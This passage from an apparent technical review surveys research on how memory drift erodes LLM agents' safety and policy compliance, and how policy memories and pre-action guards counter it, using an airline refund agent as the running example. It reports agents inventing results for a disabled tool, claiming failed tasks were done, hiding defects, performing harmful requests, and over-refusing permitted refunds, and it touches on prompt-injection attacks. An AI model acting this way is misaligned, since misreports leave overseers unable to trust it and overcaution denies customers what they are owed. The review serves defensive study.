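Even GPT-5, which did best overall, failed eight of the ten service cases. Shao and colleagues suggest that questions about medicine and money trigger a model's safety training, while a routine service request does not. Claude Sonnet 4's explanations fit this account. It sent a gunshot victim to hospital despite the ratings, explaining that medical ethics came before satisfaction scores. But the cases also differ in difficulty between fields. One finance customer wanted to steal from his grandmother's retirement account, which is much easier to recognise as wrong than an unnecessary refund.

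The published prompt for the service cases also contains no refund rules, which a real company would provide. It defines success as a satisfaction score of 90 or more, so the agent pursued that goal and broke no written policy. The result is a good reason not to use customer ratings as the only feedback, but it can't show how the agent would have behaved if its prompt had included the airline's refund conditions.

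### Memories as references

Shao and colleagues suspected that the agents relied too heavily on past experience, so they added an instruction that the memories were for reference only and that the agent "must make an independent decision based on the current context". The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, which restored 12.5 of the 45 percentage points it had lost. The share of malicious requests it fulfilled fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, still far above the original 0.6%. In the 40 handwritten cases, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

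The instruction did little harm to the coding agent's ordinary work. The agent still solved 60% of the 50 ordinary software problems with it in place, though 50 problems are too few to rule out a small loss. The effect may depend on the task, since Chen, Bai and Yuille's browser agent lost part of the benefit of good advice when a warning preceded it. The instruction recovered less than half of the lost safety on every measure, so an organisation can include it but should not rely on it.

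### Lessons from harmless tasks

The handwritten memories show what a biased memory can do, but their success rates were too extreme to show what an agent would learn from ordinary work. Zhao and colleagues tested this directly by having agents learn only from harmless tasks, then measuring how often those agents carried out harmful ones.

For the web tests, agents using Agent Workflow Memory drew their workflows from 812 WebArena tasks and added nothing afterwards. They were then tested on BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks such as click fraud and creating a fake identity, and on 657 web cases from Agent-SafetyBench, which cover risks such as leaks of sensitive information. In a simulated household, the agents learned from 269 harmless tasks and were then tested on 269 hazardous ones from SafeAgentBench. GPT-4o judged the results.

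The table shows the attack success rates that Zhao and colleagues measured before and after learning. The attack success rate is the percentage of test cases in which the agent behaved unsafely.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
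| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons. Some of the individual increases are small enough to be chance (Claude's on BrowserART was six tasks out of 100), but chance is unlikely to explain an increase for every model on every benchmark. The increases ranged from 6 to 14 percentage points on BrowserART and from 2 to 7 on Agent-SafetyBench. Memory made an existing problem worse, since the agents were already far from safe at the start.

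Zhao and colleagues then used ReasoningBank to let the memory grow while the agents worked, and tested them every 10 or 20 tasks. Unsafe behaviour rose quickly in the early tasks and then levelled off, but no model returned to its original level. In a longer run with Qwen3-32B, the rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55% across more than 800 tasks. Such a small increase looks more like an early loss that persists than the compounding damage Zhao and colleagues describe.

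This pattern differs from the refund simulation, where the agent changed suddenly at round 60. The kind of lesson may explain the difference. An agent can learn general advice on how to get things done from its first few tasks, whereas the refund agent changed only after a particular customer had rewarded a particular mistake. An organisation can't assume that an agent will stay stable because it has been stable for a month.

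### Why ordinary lessons weaken restraint

Zhao and colleagues argue that stored experience mostly describes how to finish a task and rarely when to refrain. If all the earlier tasks were harmless, finishing was always right, so the memory contains no examples of stopping. When a harmful request arrives, the agent reads only successful procedures.

To check this account, human annotators examined cases in which an agent behaved safely without lessons but unsafely with them, and chose one main cause for each. In some cases, the lessons contained an action that is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting something in a household. In others, they contained only a generic procedure, such as opening a container and placing an object inside. These two causes accounted for 83–100% of the BrowserART cases, depending on the model, and 61–82% of the household cases.

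In the remaining cases, the lesson mainly helped the agent produce its answer in the right format. Without the lesson, the agent had avoided harm only because its output was malformed. Better formatting accounted for up to 39% of the household cases, so part of the measured loss of safety is a gain in competence. The harm to people in the house is no less serious, but the remedy differs, because a reviewer who deletes lessons that encourage risky actions would leave the formatting advice in place.

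Longer prompts can also make models perform worse, whatever the text contains. Zhao and colleagues tested this by removing the lessons and expanding the system instruction until the prompt was as long as before. On BrowserART, GPT-4o's attack success rate was 37% without lessons, 51% with lessons from ReasoningBank and 38% with the longer instruction. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17%, 22% and 17%. The household results were similar, so the content of the lessons caused most of the increase. However, GPT-4o had written the extra text as an elaboration of the original instruction, including its constraints, which may have made the agents slightly more careful.

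Agents also behaved unsafely more often when they retrieved more lessons for each task, even though each lesson was harmless, in tests with GPT-4o on Agent-SafetyBench. Household agents that read seven or nine lessons did worse than those that read one or three. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by having agents retrieve fewer lessons, but the agents then lose some of the help that memory provides.

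A smaller test by Shao and colleagues suggests that the tendency to prioritise finishing a task also affects honesty. They gave agents 30 tasks that required a disabled tool, so the only honest answer was to report the failure. With a memory of about 1,300 earlier plans, GPT-4.1 invented a result in 70% of the tasks, up from 60% without memory. Qwen3-Coder-480B went from 63% to 73%. Each increase is only three tasks, so the evidence is tentative.

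The way a system selects memories could strengthen the bias. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a system that keeps memories according to task performance alone will gradually lose the ones that matter for safety. A note such as "ask for proof of illness before refunding" makes conversations longer without making customers happier. A memory store that ranks notes by their contribution to task success would eventually drop it and keep the note about quick refunds.

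### Refusal lessons and over-refusal

If the memory lacks examples of stopping, the obvious remedy is to add some. Zhao and colleagues gave agents 50 harmful tasks as well as harmless ones, and varied which experiences from the harmful tasks went into memory. One version stored only refusals, another only cases where the agent carried out the task, and a third stored both.

With GPT-4o on web tasks, stored examples of harmful actions made the agent steadily less safe. Stored refusals largely prevented this decline, even when the memory also contained harmful actions. But they also led the agent to complete fewer harmless tasks, because it began to refuse requests it should have accepted (over-refusal). The agent can therefore overgeneralise from examples of refusing as well as from examples of acting.

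An airline's LLM agent that remembers refusing a refund to an uninsured passenger may later refuse one to an insured passenger who is ill. This deprives the passenger of a refund the policy grants, whereas paying a forbidden refund costs the airline money. If a test counts only forbidden actions, an agent that stops paying forbidden refunds but starts refusing permitted ones will appear to have improved. The airline therefore needs test cases where the policy permits a refund as well as cases where it forbids one.

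### Memories that are already flawed

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a later point, when misleading experience is already in the store. It has 108 questions in seven fields, including finance, privacy and customer service, and 83 tasks in simulated environments such as email. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a mixture of correct and misleading memories for each question and task, and people then reviewed them. The misleading memories are mostly accurate but omit a condition or generalise too far. For example, one type of privacy error treats consent given once as permission for all later uses of the data.

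Each case has three rounds of related requests, and the agent's answer is added to memory after each round. In one version, a language model plays a biased user who praises risky shortcuts and complains about careful answers. Another model judges whether each answer contains the error that the memory encourages.

The models gave misleading answers much more often when they had memory. In the first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a misleading answer to 27% of the questions without memory and 67% with it. For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 51% to 85%. Feedback from the biased user raised the rate further. Across the nine models, the average rose from 76% to 86% over three rounds with this feedback, but stayed at about 75% without it.

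The results are much less clear for the tool-using tasks, which are closer to an agent's real work. Xie and colleagues report runs without memory for two models, and these went wrong about as often as the runs with memory. Qwen3-32B failed 78% of the first-round tasks without memory and 77% with it. By the third round, it failed 89% in both conditions. The rise can't be evidence of drift, since it also appears without memory. The later tasks may be harder.

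An instruction to examine memories critically lowered the average first-round rate on the questions from 76% to 56%, but had little effect on the tool-using tasks. Giving the agent a tool to correct its own memories worked better. It cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-round rate on the questions from 67% to 19%, although the agent could also search the web, which may explain part of the drop. On the tool-using tasks, the same model's rate fell from 75% to 54%. The models also became worse at spotting misleading entries as the rounds went on, so organisations can't rely on agents to keep their own memories free of them.

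### From harmful requests to company policy

These experiments mostly measure whether an agent carries out requests that almost anyone would call harmful, whereas an airline wants to know how often its agent breaks the airline's own rules. The two are related, but a rate measured for one can't be used directly as an estimate of the other.

Let p be the share of tasks in which the compliant response is to decline. Let a₀ be the share of those tasks in which the agent acts anyway at the time of approval, and aₜ the share after t tasks. If nothing else changes, the loss of compliance is:

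C(M₀) − C(Mₜ) = p (aₜ − a₀)

GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART rose by 13 percentage points. If one task in a thousand is a harmful request, the same rise would add about 1.3 violations per 10,000 tasks. If one passenger in ten asks for a refund that the policy forbids, it would add 130, though the 13 points are only illustrative here because nobody has measured the change for refunds. A modest shift in ordinary refund decisions can therefore cause more violations than a large shift in the response to rare harmful requests.

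There is reason to expect accumulated experience to weaken compliance with business rules more than refusals of harmful requests. Developers train models to refuse requests for malware and fraud, but no model is trained to refuse refunds to a particular airline's passengers. Only the policy text in the prompt discourages the agent from following a lesson that breaks such a rule. The many failures in the service cases also support this expectation.

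There are also reasons to expect less drift. A clear written rule gives the agent something specific to follow, and the refund simulation had no such rule. An airline agent also routinely declines requests, so its memory would contain refusals without anyone adding them, if the judge counts correct refusals as successes. A judge that relies on customer satisfaction will record them as failures. A written rule is also not a reliable defence, since the agents tested by Liang and colleagues used remembered procedures to justify breaking an explicit prohibition.

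### Drift without an attacker

Another difficulty with MemEvoBench is that it mixes memories that an attacker might plant with errors that an agent might make by itself. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should test drift without an attacker separately from attacks. A successful attack shows that harmful influence can enter the agent by one route, but not how often an agent goes wrong when nobody interferes, a frequency they regard as unknown.

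The survey also describes how such drift could begin. When an agent decides whether to keep a new lesson, it can check how useful the lesson was and whether anyone has authorised its wider use. A successful task is evidence only that the lesson was useful. If the agent also treats success as authorisation, it can turn one acceptable exception into a standing procedure. Chen, Feng and colleagues present this as a possible mechanism and do not claim that usefulness and safety always conflict.

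*SEABench* (2026) is designed to isolate this kind of drift. The agent first works through ordinary tasks and may revise its memory procedures, tools and controller files. The researchers then switch learning off and give it safety tests. They count a failure as drift only if the earlier changes had helped the agent adapt and contributed to the failure, and if the same agent without those changes does not fail. This rules out failures that would have happened anyway, whereas MemEvoBench's tool-using tasks do not rule them out. But because the agent can change more than its memory, a failure on SEABench may not come from a lesson.

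Other new benchmarks test current models on rules that look more like company policy, but they don't measure how compliance changes as an agent learns. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tested 19 models on 41 workplace tasks. In one task, a customer's comment falsely claims that the company has approved a 20% credit, and the agent should not repeat the claim as fact. Every model committed at least one violation across the tasks. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), agents obeyed every prohibition in 91.2% of the 2,640 trials that included any, and most of their failures on those tasks came from incomplete work. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested something closer to the cause that Zhao and colleagues propose. It made 12 open models more persistent in finishing their work, and violations of workplace rules increased in 21 of 24 comparisons.

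No one appears to have repeated the experiments of Shao and Zhao on the leading models of 2026. The tests by Liang and colleagues are the closest substitute, and their results were mixed. Memory changed Fable 5's behaviour little in most of the tests but made GPT-5.6 much more likely to hide defects.

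## Stating policy so that an agent and a checker can apply it

An agent may pay a refund it should have refused because it never received the current policy, or because it read the rule and acted against it. In either case, nothing stopped the payment. Each of these faults needs a different fix, so it helps to measure them separately.

### Delivery, adherence and enforcement

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a customer who had suffered a service outage. The company's policy set a fixed order of remedies. The agent had to check what the customer was entitled to, open a ticket and offer a 30-day extension. If the customer declined, it had to offer a 50% credit, and it could refund up to $500 only if the customer declined that too. The agent could not have guessed this order, so it had to look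 it up.

Every agent could fetch the same policy text with the same tool, but the researchers varied how agents got access to their tools. In one setup, the agent saw all the tools from the start. In another, a coordinator passed the request to specialist agents. The third setup used Skilder, the researchers' own product, in which the agent loads a role (a bundle of tools and instructions) and the server rejects calls to tools outside it. Six models ran each scenario five times, giving 30 runs per setup.

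Delivery was almost perfect in the first two scenarios, where agents fetched the policy in 179 of 180 runs. Adherence was much worse, partly because agents often described the extension to the customer without calling the tool that records the offer. In the last scenario, Stettler and colleagues also tested enforcement by adding a guard that rejected any refund until the earlier steps were on record. The table shows the number of successful runs out of 30 in each scenario, and the number of runs in the last scenario where the agent paid a refund too early.

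| Setup | Offer the extension | Offer the credit | Complete the refund stage | Refund paid too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools visible | 22 | 20 | 20 | 9 |
| Specialist agents | 12 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Skilder, no guard | 19 | 19 | 25 | 5 |
| All tools visible, with guard | not run | not run | 27 | 0 |
| Skilder, with guard | not run | not run | 24 | 0 |

The guard prevented every early refund, with or without Skilder, but some agents failed to recover after a rejection and did not finish the task. With all tools visible, the guard blocked a refund in eight runs, and in six of those the agent went on to issue a valid refund. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed every run in both setups without a guard, so the guard mainly helped weaker models. The tools and the authorisation layer were simulated, and 30 runs are too few to rank setups that differ by three or four successes.

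An agent can also receive the right text and fail to act on it. In a separate refund scenario, Opus 4.7 failed three of ten runs with Skilder, partly because it mistook the company's genuine instructions for a prompt injection, which is text an attacker plants to take over an agent. Similarly, *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports 55 test episodes in which the correct, latest value was among the memories the agent had retrieved, but the agent acted on it in only 30.

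### When the written rule is wrong

Stettler and colleagues assumed that the written policy matched what the company wanted. Choi and colleagues study cases where it does not. They distinguish the written policy, π_spec, from the required policy, π_req, which gives the answers the organisation actually wants. Both are functions of the kind defined earlier, which permit or deny an action a in a state σ. The policy gap is the set of cases where they disagree:

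Gap(π_spec, π_req) = {(σ, a) : π_spec(σ, a) ≠ π_req(σ, a)}

An agent can fail by breaking the written rule, which Choi and colleagues call an execution failure, or by following a written rule that is wrong, which they call an alignment failure. Making the agent more obedient helps only with execution failures. If the written rule is wrong, an action check built from the written policy will enforce the mistake too.

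Choi and colleagues' main example is a clause in τ-bench's airline policy that lets the agent offer $50 per passenger to someone who complains about a delayed flight "and wants to change or cancel the reservation". Read literally, the clause excludes a passenger who had the same delay but wants to keep the booking. In the benchmark's answer key, however, the correct action is to compensate that passenger. Choi and colleagues treat the answer key as the required policy and the clause as the error.

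Others who have examined the benchmark disagree. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, considers the clause ambiguous because the words about changing or cancelling could set a condition or only describe the usual case. Agents mostly treated them as a condition, and passed the two affected tasks in one of 24 attempts. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a reduced version of the benchmark, leaves out tasks whose answer keys contradict the policy, including keys that issue certificates when the required preconditions aren't met. That approach treats the written rule as correct and the answer key as wrong. An agent can't settle such a disagreement by studying the text harder, so someone with authority over the policy has to decide what it should require.

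The policy's owner can find many of these problems before running an agent. Cao checks whether each clause covers the situation, handles edge cases, combines clearly with other clauses and avoids unstated assumptions. This audit found 15 ambiguities in the airline policy and two in the retail policy from the text alone. For example, passengers can't modify a basic economy flight but can upgrade its cabin, and the policy leaves open whether they can then modify the flight. Deciding which readings are defensible involves some judgement, and Cao audited only these two policies.

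Three models passed 37% of attempts at the seven airline tasks affected by an ambiguous policy rule, compared with 51% at the other tasks. The retail ambiguities caused no failures because the retail tools rejected the disputed actions however the agent read the rule, whereas the airline tools do not check whether a passenger is eligible for a cancellation or compensation. A single sentence in the policy would have settled whether the upgrade route is allowed, but a later version of the benchmark patched the affected tasks one at a time, and ended up allowing the route in one task and refusing it in another.

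### How PolicyBank revises an agent's reading of the rules

Choi and colleagues designed PolicyBank to correct policy gaps during testing. It leaves the policy document unchanged and revises a separate memory of how to interpret it. A second language model, the Policy Agent, writes the first draft of this memory from the policy, the tool definitions and the database structure. Each entry, called an insight, covers one use of one tool, such as cancelling an insured booking. It states when it applies, what the agent must verify, who is eligible and what to do in each case.

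The agent then works through a series of test tasks. When a customer makes a new kind of request, the agent calls a retrieval tool, looks through the entry headings and reads the relevant entries in full. If a customer who asked about baggage then asks to cancel, the agent can fetch the cancellation rules.

After each task, a developer marks the result as a pass or fail and explains what should have happened, for example that the passenger was due compensation whether or not they wanted to change the booking. The Policy Agent reads the trajectory and this feedback, and judges whether the agent broke the written rule or followed a wrong one. It then adds an entry, revises an existing one or leaves the memory unchanged. In the compensation case, the revised entry should still require a confirmed delay and an eligible passenger, but no longer a wish to change the booking. The agent can retrieve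 the new wording from the next task onwards.

Choi and colleagues found three kinds of gap in the benchmark. The first is ambiguous scope, where the policy gives examples that read like a complete list. The insurance clause mentions only health and weather reasons, but the answer key also accepts others. The second is a missing exception. The airline forbids changes of destination, but the answer key allows a switch between two New York airports. The shop allows exchanges only for a different version of a product, which would stop a customer from swapping a broken chair for an identical one. The third is a false dependency, such as the link between compensation and a wish to change the booking.

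Each of the ten original tasks with a gap has three "sister tasks" that test whether a correction carries over. One is simpler, another involves a different customer or booking, and the third adds complications. In the compensation family, the simpler version has a passenger who refuses any change to the booking. The complicated one has a passenger who doesn't know the reservation number and gives the wrong number of travellers. The sister tasks came immediately after the original, so they don't show whether the agent would still apply the correction weeks later.

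### What the corrections achieved

The table shows the percentage of sister tasks that agents passed in a single attempt, and then the percentage they passed in all four attempts. Synapse is a memory method that shows the agent its successful past trajectories.

| Method | Airline, Gemini 3 Pro | Airline, Claude Opus 4.5 | Retail, Gemini 3 Pro | Retail, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1 / 0 | 30 / 9 | 31 / 0 | 47 / 22 |
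| Synapse | 2 / 0 | 33 / 10 | 36 / 11 | 27 / 14 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 1 / 0 | 31 / 10 | 39 / 11 | 30 / 10 |
| ReasoningBank | 23 / 10 | 45 / 16 | 64 / 24 | 45 / 28 |
| PolicyBank | 74 / 48 | 72 / 40 | 83 / 55 | 78 / 67 |

PolicyBank did best in every column. Its single-attempt pass rate on the original tasks was also 2 to 7 percentage points higher than without memory, so the corrections did not make ordinary work worse. Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory discard the failures that would reveal a wrong rule.

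Choi and colleagues state that PolicyBank closes up to 82% of the gap to a "human oracle", an agent that receives clarifications written by people. This figure comes from single attempts at the airline tasks with Gemini, where the oracle passed 90% and PolicyBank raised the pass rate from 1% to 74%, a gain of 73 out of a possible 89 points. When the agent had to pass all four attempts, the oracle reached 87% and PolicyBank 48%, which closes about 55% of the gap. The stricter measure matters more to an airline, since passengers with the same claim should get the same answer. Choi and colleagues also state that existing memory methods achieve near-zero success, but this is true only of Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory with Gemini on the airline tasks.

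Most of the improvement depended on the developer's explanations. With only pass or fail marks, PolicyBank passed 31% of the airline sister tasks in a single attempt and none of them in all four attempts. It passed 52% of the original airline tasks in all four attempts, compared with 58% without memory. A failing mark does not show which clause caused the failure. PolicyBank therefore needs a trusted person who knows the right answer and explains it, which is feasible in testing before launch but hard to sustain across thousands of live conversations.

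There are two further reasons for caution. First, the Policy Agent's instructions include sample insights that closely resemble the gaps in the test. One is that phrases like "if user wants to X" often describe when to check eligibility and are not conditions for it, which is almost the answer to the compensation case. Another is to be lenient towards customers with some form of coverage. Second, all four gaps in the test come from a written rule that is too strict, so the right correction always permits more. The sister tasks can't show whether PolicyBank would also learn that a refund rule is too generous.

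### When the agent revises a rule wrongly

Choi and colleagues describe one revision that went wrong. The agent at first refused to cancel an insured booking because the passenger's reason was neither health nor weather. After feedback, the Policy Agent broadened the entry, and the agent passed the sister tasks. But three tasks later in the benchmark's numbering, the broader entry led it to approve an ineligible voluntary cancellation. A second round of feedback narrowed the entry to unforeseen reasons. Such a mistake does no harm during testing, but in live use the airline would have approved ineligible cancellations until somebody noticed.

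People make similar mistakes when they rewrite rules. The human-written clarification of the insurance clause appears in two versions, one covering unforeseen circumstances and the other covering any reason the passenger gives. One related task expects the agent to accept a change of plans as a reason. The detailed clarification of the compensation clause lists silver or gold membership and travel insurance as grounds for compensation, but omits flying in business class, which the original policy includes. If it replaced the original, some business class passengers would lose a benefit that nobody meant to remove.

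A reviewer should therefore compare each revised insight with the clause it interprets, and list the actions that the revision newly permits or forbids. PolicyBank's format makes this easier because each entry names a tool and its conditions. The revision can remain a proposal, with the old entry, the trajectory and the developer's comment attached, until the policy's owner approves it.

The airline should test the agent on cases on both sides of the new boundary as well as read the entry, because experiments by Liang and colleagues showed that a note's wording is a poor guide to what the agent will do with it. For the insurance clause, these cases might include an illness, a lost job and a change of mind, each with and without insurance. Once the owner approves an insight, the airline should also add it to the written policy. Otherwise the agent will propose a certificate under the new reading,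 and an action check that still uses the old text will block it.

Repeated revision can also make lessons less reliable. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that models that keep rewriting their lessons group unrelated cases together, lose important distinctions and accumulate small errors. In one comparison, accuracy was 43.2% when the model rewrote its memory in place, 50.0% when it could only add to it, and 76.6% when it kept the raw trajectories. The comparison did not include PolicyBank, but PolicyBank also revises entries in place. An organisation that uses it should keep the cases behind each entry and test each revision against all of them, not just the latest.

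### Lessons that outlast a policy

If the airline tightens its refund rules, it can replace the policy text in a minute, but the agent's memory will still hold lessons it wrote under the old rules. No experiment described here changed a company's policy in this way. The closest ones changed an agent's tools or withdrew a business rule, and they suggest that new text alone may not change what an agent has already learned to do.

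In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents complete a task and then silently changed one detail of the tool. In one case, the name of a calendar tool's field for participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". The tool still accepted requests that used the old field name but ignored the participants listed in them. Six models, including GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then received a similar task. When the documentation was complete, agents with no experience succeeded in 88–100% of tasks, and agents with outdated experience in 26–49%. Many experienced agents used the old field even though the tool definition they were given listed the new one. In 347 of 348 failed runs, they also told the user the task was done.

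Experience helped agents when it was current and hurt them when it was outdated. When the documentation left out what a number meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest, agents succeeded in 63% of tasks without experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience. Success fell further with more practice under the old version, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. Storing the experience as written notes or reusable scripts reduced the damage but did not remove it.

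A version number and a notice that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. Putting an instruction to read the documentation in the system prompt lowered success to 29%, because agents followed it on the earlier task but not afterwards. Attaching either the same instruction or the documentation itself to the new request raised success to 99%. An airline could likewise attach the current refund clause to each refund request instead of relying on the system prompt. That will help only if the clause is clear, since success was still 25% when agents were pointed to incomplete documentation.

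Agents also did much better when they had to read back what they had stored and correct any mismatch. With complete documentation, success rose to 91%, but this took more than twice the usual number of model calls. Reading back works poorly for policy because a refund that breaks the new rule looks like any other refund in the booking record, whereas a calendar entry with no participants is visibly wrong. To catch the bad refund, the agent or an action check has to compare it with the current policy.

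Old lessons can also lead agents to follow a ban after the organisation has lifted it. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six one-line memories, including one that warned against repeating a discount. A newer record had withdrawn the warning, but agents would see that record only if they looked up the memory's source. They could look up sources for two of the six memories. They checked the right one in about a fifth of episodes, and in 75–77% of episodes they made the decision that fitted the old ban.

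When Nakayashiki assigned one of the two lookups to the right record, the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. In a related test, a one-sentence instruction to prioritise memories that limit a possible action worked about as well, but showing the date of the latest record beside each memory made no clear difference. Unlike the agents that ignored a renamed field, these agents nearly always followed the new record once they had read it, perhaps because the archive marked it as current and returned it just before the decision. The scenario was artificial, though, and does not show how often real memories contain withdrawn rules.

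A single change can also make several lessons out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios about everyday life and found that the models struggle to recognise when one change should invalidate related memories. If the airline stops accepting work conflicts as a reason for an insured cancellation, lessons about asking for an employer's letter or offering an upgrade first may need removing too.

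Labelling lessons can help if software acts on the labels. When Xu and colleagues recorded the service version in a memory file, the loss from outdated experience fell only from 27 to 20 percentage points. The harness could store each lesson with the policy clauses in force when the agent wrote it. If one of those clauses changed, the harness could then withhold the lesson until somebody had retested it. Lessons that mention no rule, such as advice to offer upset customers an early refund, are harder to handle. To find lessons like this one, the airline would have to search the trajectories behind its lessons for every task in which the agent used the refund tool or discussed a refund.

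## Checking each action before it runs

Even if the airline overlooks a lesson its agent wrote under the old refund rules, an action check can stop a payment that the current rules forbid. When the agent writes a tool call, the harness sends the call to the check and runs the tool only if the check permits it.

The check needs to know who the agent is acting for, which tool it wants to use, with what arguments, and the current state, such as the booking record and the conversation so far. It then gives one of three answers:

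check(identity, tool, arguments, state) → permit, block or ask a person

This is the policy function ψ from earlier, with the person's identity listed separately and a third answer for doubtful cases. If the check blocks a call, the agent receives a message instead of the tool's result, usually with a reason, so it can complete a missing step or explain the refusal to the customer.

The wording of that message can affect what the agent does next. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a default message that gives the reason and adds, "Please try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task". This makes sense if an attacker's text has diverted the agent from a legitimate request. But if a passenger isn't entitled to a refund, the same message encourages the agent to find another way to pay one. An airline's message should name the rule and state what would satisfy it,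 or state that nothing will.

### From a policy document to guard code

Most policies are written in prose, so someone has to turn them into rules that software can apply. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) use language models to do most of this work before the agent starts serving customers. The IBM Research team calls the results ToolGuards, and Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* documents a version that developers can add to their own agents.

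In the first phase, a model reads the policy and descriptions of the agent's tools, then lists the rules that apply to each tool. It searches again for rules it missed, splits compound rules into single conditions and merges duplicates. It also records the passage each rule came from. If a rule can't be checked from the tool's arguments, the conversation or the company's records, the model sets it aside with an explanation. The model also writes example requests that comply with each rule and others that break it. An expert can then correct the list in an interface that highlights policy sentences that no rule covers.

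Next, a model turns the examples into automated tests and writes a short function for each rule. If a function fails a test or contains a type error, the model receives the error and tries again, until every test passes or it runs out of attempts.

In the second phase, while the agent is working, the harness runs a tool's guard just before each call to that tool. The guard calls all of the tool's rule functions and can look up further information with read-only tools. If every function permits the call, the tool runs. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation of the violation and has to revise its plan.

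### A guard for cancelling a reservation

In τ-bench's airline policy, passengers can cancel within 24 hours of booking, or at any time if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, holders of basic economy and economy tickets need travel insurance that covers their reason for cancelling, and the written policy limits covered reasons to health or weather. The agent must get the customer's explicit confirmation before any cancellation. The pseudocode below expresses these rules. It also checks the customer's identity and refers unclear cases to a person, whereas the guards that Zwerdling and colleagues describe only permit or block actions.

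```
guard_cancel(customer, reservation_id, conversation, records):
    r = records.find(reservation_id)

    if r is missing or r.owner != customer.verified_id:
        return BLOCK("No such booking for this customer.")
    if not customer_confirmed(conversation, r):
        return BLOCK("Ask the customer to confirm first.")

    if r.booked within last 24 hours or r.airline_cancelled:
        return PERMIT
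    if r.cabin not in [basic_economy, economy]:
        return PERMIT
    if not r.has_insurance:
        return BLOCK("This fare needs insurance after 24 hours.")

    reason = stated_reason(conversation)
    if reason is unclear:
        return ASK_PERSON("Does the insurance cover this reason?")
    if reason in [health, weather]:
        return PERMIT
    return BLOCK("The insurance does not cover this reason.")
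```

Most lines compare fields in the booking record, which software does reliably. The functions `customer_confirmed` and `stated_reason` are harder to write because they must interpret a conversation. They should read only the customer's messages. Otherwise, an agent could pass the check by writing that the customer had confirmed. It is unclear how well ToolGuards handle such conditions. Zwerdling and colleagues list the conversation among a guard's inputs, but *PolicyGuard* (2026), a later paper that uses ToolGuard as a baseline, describes the generated guards as having no access to it.

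### How well the generated guards work

To test the first phase, Zwerdling and colleagues compared the models' lists of rules with handmade lists for the 14 airline tools. GPT-4o found 77% of the relevant passages, and 88% of the passages it selected were relevant. When they added unrelated retail rules to the end of the document, GPT-4o's combined score on these two measures fell from 0.80 to 0.65. Missing passages are the greater concern, because an expert can quickly delete an irrelevant rule but has to reread the policy to notice a missing one.

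The researchers also wrote 61 tests for the six tools that change records. GPT-4.1's code passed 82% of them on average when written from the handmade lists, and 75% when written from the generated ones. The weakest guard passed 54%. Many errors occurred because the code crashed before it could permit a valid request, so customers would sometimes be denied things they were entitled to.

The team tested complete conversations on the 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, running each task ten times. The guards raised the average pass rate from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks that the agent passed all ten times from 22.7% to 50.0%. Prompting the agent to reconsider the policy before each action raised that share to only 27.3%.

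These results leave out the other 28 airline tasks, so they don't show how often the guards would block a permitted action. The guards raised 217 alerts in 100 of the conversations. Zwerdling and colleagues note that an unnecessary alert can be as harmful as a missed one, but they don't report how many of the 217 were unnecessary.

### What different rule systems can express

An airline might want to limit refunds to $500, pay them only to insured passengers, and require the agent to offer a credit first. Each of these rules needs different information, and some systems can't express all three.

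In Progent, a rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule can allow a refund when the amount is at most 500. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and the system blocks any call that matches no rule. This is enough to enforce the $500 limit. But the conditions refer only to the arguments, so a rule can't check whether the passenger has insurance or the agent has already offered a credit.

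Such simple rules have the advantage that software can compare two sets of them exactly. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that a set of rules P allows. A new version P′ grants no extra permissions if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent has a language model write permission rules for each task and revise them as the agent learns more. A program called an SMT solver can prove whether a revision only removes permissions, across every possible combination of arguments to a tool call. If so, the revision takes effect automatically. Revisions that add any permissions require approval. An organisation can also set fixed rules that the model can't override.

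Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other data the agent reads. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. The system automatically approved every request for more permissions here, so the result does not show what the approval step adds. When people reviewed the rules and the requests, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of revisions needed approval, so the reviewers had little work to do.

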